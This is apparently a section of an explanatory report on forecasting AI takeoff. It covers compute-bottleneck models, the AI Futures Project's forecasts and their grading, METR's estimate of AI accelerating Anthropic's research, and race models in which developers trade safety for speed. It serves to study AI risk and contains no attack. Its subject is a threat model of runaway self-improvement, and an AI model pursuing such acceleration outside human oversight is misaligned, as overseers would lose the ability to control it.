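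An r below 1 doesn't rule out acceleration either, because software is only one feedback loop. In the economic loop, AI products earn money that pays for more chips. Davidson and three co-authors worked out the general condition for acceleration in a 2026 working paper, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Roughly, progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A software loop of 0.7 and an economic loop of 0.4 would together be enough, though the economic loop would be slower because chips take time to build.

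### Whether a shortage of compute stops the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI workers. If a laboratory suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait in a queue. The standard equation ignores this. To include it, economists replace L with a combination of labour L and experimental compute K:

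F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Start with K = L = 1, so that F is 1, and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches 2^(1/|ρ|). Unlimited labour then speeds up research by only a fixed factor:

| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
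| 0 or more | No limit |

In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the cap for ρ = −0.2 is likewise about 30. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's objection that if the inputs are complements (ρ is negative), acceleration can last only until compute runs short. This is true, but the table shows that it leaves open how large the speed-up could get first. A thirtyfold speed-up would allow decades of progress in a few years, while a doubling would hardly matter. Epoch AI also says that nobody has a good estimate of ρ.

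Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well compute and research labour substitute for each other. They collected wages, compute prices, staff numbers and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, giving 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

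They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Their first equation used raw compute and gave σ = 2.58. Their second used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, since an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. It gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

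The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers. With σ above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. With σ below 1, it requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

The second equation fits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, but this is weak evidence for it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Their second equation also uses training compute as an explanatory variable, so nearly the same series appears on both sides and part of the good fit is automatic. They warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

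One reply to the bottleneck argument is that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude and research did not stall, though it should have if either input were a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the formula but less persuasive against the version with near-frontier experiments.

Another reply is that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI workers. If A multiplies both inputs, doubling it doubles F whatever the value of ρ, and the original condition r > 1 applies again. Whitfill and Wu answer that companies use efficiency gains to build stronger models, so frontier experiments grow too. The disagreement seems to depend on whether AI researchers could make progress by improving models of a fixed size. They probably could for some time if the goal were to run the same AI labour on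 less compute, but it is less clear that they could build much more capable systems this way.

Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with two possible equations for capability, A × T and min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of software, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. The equations give the same result as long as A is below T. But if T stays at 10 while A rises from 10 to 1,000, capability rises from 100 to 10,000 in the first equation and stays at 100 in the second.

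If A had always been below T, a record of the largest models couldn't distinguish these equations, but tests of new methods on small models can. The second equation is an extreme case. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less gloomy explanation, that companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other methods.

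Experiments would help more than further arguments about old data. METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for a given budget. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people kept producing gains. The result for agents comes from a single run, and newer systems may do better, but the experiment directly measured the response to more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues also propose giving teams in a laboratory random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive but would address the dispute more directly than wage data.

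### Davidson's compute-centric model

Larger models add a path from present systems to full automation. In 2023 Davidson published a model that starts from the computation needed to train an AI system able to do all human cognitive work. Davidson guessed 10^36 arithmetic operations using the algorithms of the time, and 10,000 times less for a system able to do 20% of that work. Spending on chips, better hardware and better software bring these levels closer, and AI systems take over research tasks along the way. With Davidson's preferred values, full automation came around 2040, about three and a half years after the 20% level. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, Davidson's model puts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

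A critic who read the code found an odd consequence of one assumption. Users set the computation required for 100% automation and the gap between it and the 20% level, and a formula fills in the other levels. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson guessed, but keeps the 20% level fixed, the formula stretches the whole distribution. The requirement for automating 5% of tasks then falls about twelvefold, even though the difficulty of the hardest tasks is no reason to think the easiest ones are easier. In the model, investors start spending much more once AI can automate 6% of tasks, so this change brings the investment boom forward by about two and a half years.

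The critic removed the effect by rewriting a few lines, so the fault was fixable. But a sensitivity analysis that varied only the inputs would have left the odd result looking like a finding. World3 had a similar weakness, because testing its parameters left its questionable equations unchanged.

The critic also objected to one of Davidson's general conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means it arrives earlier. This holds in the model if a user widens the gap and changes nothing else. Applying it to the world requires an argument that the parameters are independent, because whatever slows the takeoff might change other things too. For example, if a shortage of good training data made the later tasks hard to automate, investors might lose interest, and full automation would come later.

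### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting models extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder". The forecasters split most of their probability about equally between a curve in which the horizon doubled at a constant rate and one in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

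If the first doubling on the second curve takes 4.5 months, the next ones take 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach tasks of ten working years, the threshold one forecaster chose. It leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
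|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |

The model used 15 minutes. Starting with a system 900 times worse delays the result by almost four years on the first curve but only five months on the second. The second curve's date therefore depends mostly on the 10% and 4.5-month figures, and hardly at all on what AI can do now.

A computational physicist pointed this out in a long critique in 2025, and also complained that the 10% in the original model had no range of uncertainty and little justification. One argument for acceleration was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. The critic replied that the shorter delay would make recent progress look faster than it was. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove that argument and put a range on the 10% in a later version, but still disagreed with the critic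 on broader questions of method.

The forecasters had a better argument for some curve of this kind. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their time horizon must become infinite at some point. Ord's discussion of measures supports this, because a time horizon resembles the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes. An infinite horizon therefore doesn't require anything physically impossible, but it is also less significant than it sounds. It would mean perfect reliability on METR's kind of task, and such a system might still learn slowly or lack originality. The argument also gives no reason to choose 10% over 2% or 20%.

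### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. The new one has three stages:

1. AI systems take over coding. The model still extrapolates the time horizon, but it now adjusts for slower growth in compute and labour and for the help that AI gives to research.
2. AI systems acquire research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until they match the best human researcher.
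3. AI systems do all the research, and each improves its successors.

The outcome of the third stage depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is another form of the comparison between λ and β, with better choices of experiment replacing additional workers. If taste improves faster, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more compute. The simulated outcomes range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more compute arrives.

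The new model moved the central forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, to around 2032. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, and says the new equations changed its views more than new evidence did. A reader of the earlier forecast would therefore have needed to allow for an error of several years from the choice of equations alone.

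The AI Futures Project also says that only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgement. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes and data shortages. Lifland also raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Publishing both sets of numbers lets readers see which part of a forecast comes from the equations and which from judgement.

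### How much evidence the numbers contain

Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. To get these estimates, they put ranges on three main quantities: the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They then ran the model many times with random values from those ranges.

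One critic argued that so detailed a model was misleading given how little evidence supported its inputs, and that the paper offered no evidence about the limits. Davidson accepted the first point in part, removed the word "exactly" from the paper's opening and added warnings about guesswork. Davidson replied to the second that the paper did contain some evidence. Ten years of progress at recent rates would make software roughly ten billion times as efficient. Most technologies have never improved nearly that much, which is a reason to doubt the largest explosions. Even if r starts above 1, it could well fall below 1 along the way. For other limits, Davidson had asked people with relevant expertise to guess.

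Davidson also defended the simulation, arguing that explicit numbers let others see the reasoning and change it. This seems right, and Hodges accepted a similar use for bad models, as aids to thinking. But running a model thousands of times doesn't add evidence. If the range assumed for a limit is a guess, the 20% is partly a guess too, and a reader who would have guessed differently has little reason to adopt it.

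### Which assumption decides the result

Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis is the clearest available for r. It draws six inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The analysis is more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the growth rate of efficiency. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

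The same number matters in a separate calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They multiply three quantities: the return to research (1), the gain in research effort per point (unknown), and the gain in points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of software efficiency (6.5). The product exceeds 1 if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

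Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably small, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the survey exaggerates the benefit, but also that the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the latest figure.

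Their return of 1 assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year. If it grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's higher estimate, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% would then exceed the threshold, and the conclusion would reverse even though AI's effect on researchers had not changed.

Both calculations keep the equations fixed, however. Tadepalli's model excludes the compute needed for training and experiments, so its 49% assumes that neither becomes a bottleneck. When Whitfill and Wu changed the equation but kept the data, an explosion went from plausible to very unlikely. The role of experimental compute therefore seems the more basic assumption, because it determines whether r above 1 is enough for an explosion. An acceleration could also be real but brief. If training consists of two equally costly steps and AI improves only one of them, even reducing that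 step's cost to zero only halves the total.

AI companies could narrow down both assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues note that public estimates of training compute have been poor since 2024, which is one reason the growth rate of efficiency is so uncertain. They ask companies to publish their training compute and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI workers.

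## Comparing takeoff forecasts with what happened

Outsiders lack the data to settle which takeoff equations are right, but the dates of some forecasts have already passed. *AI 2027* is the easiest to check, because the AI Futures Project included many numbers and dates in it and has graded it twice. The same forecasters have also revised their model-based dates every few months and explained why, so readers can see how much of each revision came from evidence.

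### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's valuation roughly illustrates the calculation. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

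The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average within categories first, so that computing power counted only once, and got 58% to 66%. It reasoned that most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve, not how much compute there will be. That seems right, and the graders probably didn't choose this method to favour themselves, since it lowered the grade.

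In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table stretches that timetable by each grade.

| Method | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Headline grade | 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

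The choice of average moves the start of takeoff by 11 months. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved its own dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual scores also depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' published curve. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

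The least reliable score was for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research. Uplift drives the feedback loop, so it matters more than valuations. The AI Futures Project scored uplift as behind schedule, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used 75%. Part of this rise may come from a change in the list of predictions. The project left benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 out of the new grade, including one that was badly wrong. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Dropping old predictions is sensible for measuring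 the current pace, but it makes the earlier 65% and the new 75% not strictly comparable.

A single figure for pace also leaves out predicted events that did not happen. In the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, which the AI Futures Project counts as a miss. The scenario also gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months, but the real lead was at most two months.

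### How other forecasters did on 2025

A grade of 65% is hard to interpret without other forecasters' results for comparison. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The last column below shows the predicted rise divided by the actual rise.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Predicted rise ÷ actual rise |
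|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |

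The forecasts for research problems and mathematics were very good. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was off by 7 points, barely better than a forecast of no change, which would have been off by 9. On public concern, the forecasters did worse than that. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, and the result was about 0.6%.

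*AI 2027* also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public attention to AI, so it seems to have been about as accurate as its peers on near-term benchmarks. It was more accurate than the survey on revenue, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A year of benchmark scores is evidently not enough to show whose view of takeoff is more accurate.

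### A year of revised dates

The new equations in the December 2025 AI Futures Model moved the forecast date for automated coding three to five years later. The forecasters' next two revisions moved it earlier. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main source of the change |
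|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New equations |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data and judgement |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New kinds of evidence and judgement |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) drew on results from three new AI models and an improved version of METR's test. Partly because of these data, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. This second change was a judgement about how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, which measurements of the models' time horizons could not have supplied.

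If ten doublings remain, the shorter doubling time cuts 15 months from the forecast. Dividing the required horizon by three removes 1.6 doublings, which cuts about 6 months at the new rate. By this simple arithmetic, the change to the doubling time, which relied on data, had the larger effect, though the full model includes other factors.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the automated coder in May 2028.

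In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4. Starting from 4 instead of 2 would have brought the date forward by eight months, to September 2027. Kokotajlo used a lower figure partly because a METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this result was biased downward. There was also some reason to be wary of the April survey, because in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and had noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

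The August update also changed the equations so that software improvements took effect only after a new training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the revenue, uplift and time-horizon methods gave similar dates. But the three methods could easily agree and all be wrong, because the same people had chosen the parameters for all of them, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift method before setting the uplift values. The AI Futures Project disclosed both facts and acknowledged that the forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

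### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best out-of-sample test so far came less than three months later, when METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. About 2.5 full-time-equivalent METR staff had worked at the company for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

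Their public estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Eighty per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to check their August forecasts. Even the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The original *AI 2027* scenario did better, placing this acceleration about five months later than METR's estimate implies. The scenario had been too fast overall in both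 grades, but it was now too slow on AI's acceleration of progress, which matters most for takeoff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing secrets that might help its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

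### Whether the measurement could explain the miss

METR's result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

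The 80% is even less certain. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up will also buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. The argument uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55 = 1.46, so labour accounts for less than half of the increase. Separating the two matters for predicting what comes next, even if AI also caused the extra spending on compute, because a laboratory can't keep doubling its compute as easily as it can copy software.

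The table shows how these choices affect the acceleration due to AI.

| Total acceleration | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, all developers | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5, low end of METR's interval | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 1.9, METR's main figure | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 2.8, high end of METR's interval | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The top row would not have been very surprising. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

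People also disagree about what made the curve steeper. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores had a similar break in 2024. Their slope roughly doubled when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's break in late 2025 might be the same one-off change, only later. Epoch AI had likewise found that three of four capability measures were best fitted by separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep.

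Another possibility is that a larger model caused a jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are bigger than its earlier Opus models, and Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope. The unreleased models in METR's data rule out an unchanged slope. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It sees AI's effect mainly in the fact that progress was still fast a year later, but critics can't test that claim without the redacted evidence.

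### Parameters and equations

If METR's figure is about right, the parameters are the first thing to doubt. Cotra explains why researchers must speed up much more than overall progress does. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software, so doubling the overall rate requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Software research needs compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of the software speedup. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at a required labour uplift of about 10, and Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about 12.

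By the same arithmetic, an overall acceleration of 1.7 requires software to improve 2 to 2.4 times as fast and a labour uplift of about 4 to 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo's August values imply a coding uplift of only 2.5 by November. For the uplift to rise from 2 to 5 by then, uplift minus 1 would have had to double every month and a half instead of every five months. It seems more likely that the starting value was too low and that discounting the staff survey so heavily was an understandable mistake.

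Some of the missing information existed in August but was not public. Anthropic said that month that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

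The model's equations may also be wrong. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the December 2025 delay to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and the model then underestimated that early speed-up. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the parameters and the model's structure, including how it treats coding close to full automation, but reached no firm conclusion. Rerunning the model with the true inputs, as climate researchers did with theirs, would help to separate errors in the inputs from errors in the equations. This would require Anthropic's real figures for labour and research compute, which outsiders don't have.

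### The new dates

Within a week of METR's report, all the forecasters behind the November update thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the best possible team of human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this happening before 2029, and the others had expected it later. The forecasters call METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. They supported it with several calculations:

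| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's share of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Trend in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

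The dates span a fairly narrow range of about 16 months, but most of the methods rely on Anthropic's own data, so one error could shift several of the dates. Davidson's date also depends on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

The first method keeps the August model and discards the simulated runs that don't match METR's estimate. Some runs do match, so the equations can produce what METR found, but this is weak evidence for them because a model with enough uncertain parameters can match many outcomes. The remaining runs also come from the extreme few per cent of the original forecast. If the true acceleration is 1.4, this method has kept the wrong runs. When the forecasters also required runs to have an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower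 than in most runs that match only the November figure.

The earlier forecasts show that any single date deserves little trust. In August, Lifland wrote that a personal forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder now looked better than the old model's forecast of December 2028. Three months later, Lifland expected a more advanced system in 2027.

### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

Evidence from a second company would show whether Anthropic is unusual. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how the company's coding agents were speeding up research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models.

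If researchers did nothing but such tasks, and checking the agents' work took no time, removing 46% of the work would make them 1/(1 − 0.46) = 1.85 times as fast. A tenfold uplift like Cotra's would require removing 90%. The savings also differ by task. A project split equally between monitoring and writing code for running models would go only about twice as fast, because most of the coding would remain.

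These figures are compatible with METR's, since the companies differ and agents also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But they measure activity, while METR tried to measure the resulting progress. In September, in an earlier report with the same title, OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

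### What remains untested

The evidence so far comes from the period before AI systems do most of the research. It supports the claim that AI can speed up research noticeably before automating it, and it counts against forecasts that this effect would still be small in late 2026. The most important claim in takeoff models is about the next phase, when each improvement is supposed to speed up the next. A company could double its pace once and then stop accelerating because ideas became harder to find or experiments had to wait for chips. Mowshowitz summarises METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

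The new forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible. If companies agree to slow down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecasts will remain untested, like the projection of Ebola cases without further aid.

If there is no slowdown, the capability index can eventually be used to tell whether the pace of progress rose once and held or a feedback loop is still increasing it. dprkay puts the current trend at 29 points a year. If that pace holds, scores will rise by 14.5 points in six months and 29 in a year. If the pace instead doubles over each year, they will rise by about 17 points in six months and 42 in a year. The two cases differ by less than 3 points after six months, and early and released versions of the same model already seem to differ by more than 1.5. A clear answer would probably take closer to a year, and the filtered model's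 median date of February 2027 will have passed by then.

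## Checking models of AI races and agreements

The takeoff forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose. Race models are used to study whether rivals would choose to slow down, and agreement models are used to study whether a deal to do so would last. Richardson thought his arms race equations described people who did not stop to think. Many models of AI races instead assume that each side works out its best choice given what its rivals will do.

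### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that others have since extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

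Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever that team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. No team wants to change s when the gain equals the cost:

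se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. The risk of disaster, 1 − s, rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as μ rises, because cutting safety rarely changes the winner when capabilities differ a lot.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 1.

| μ | Teams | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all are known |
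|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

Nobody has measured μ or e, so the model's percentages mean little, but the directions of its effects are more useful. In this model, higher enmity never makes the race safer, and a higher μ never makes it more dangerous. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but if μ is 8 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 1.6% with five. Only weak teams take risks there, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. More information also usually raises the risk, but if two teams have e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when both know everything.

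Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more important exception. In the 2013 model the best score always wins. They gave the weaker side a chance:

P(i wins) = e^(mkᵢ)/(e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, k is a side's score, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time if m is 6 and 99% of the time if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a side's chance of winning by more.

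Publishing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with high enmity, publishing raises the risk if m is above about 6 and lowers it if m is below that. They also summarise earlier work by Stafford and others as finding that a wider gap in capabilities is more dangerous between bitter rivals but safer between milder ones.

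Anyone deciding whether AI developers should reveal their capabilities would therefore need to know m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to quantify. They judge it from how certain people sounded at the time. For example, estimates in 1939–40 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which suggests low decisiveness.

Their historical cases illustrate the model more than they test it. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. They count this as a high-risk race, but risk in their equations is the chance that the winner's technology causes a disaster, which the number of missiles doesn't measure.

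### Copying whoever does better

In the evolutionary model of Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, teams do not calculate. They tend to copy strategies that earn more. An unsafe team works v times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. In a short race for a large prize, two thresholds matter:

- Teams are better off if all are safe when p > 1 − 1/v.
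- Copying leads teams to safety when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

Both thresholds follow from comparing how much of the prize B a team earns per unit of time. Two safe teams get B/2 each, and two unsafe teams get v(1 − p)B/2 each, which gives the first threshold. The second assumes a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe team gets B/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets v(1 − p)B against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one, so a safe team earns more on average only if 3v(1 − p) is below 1.

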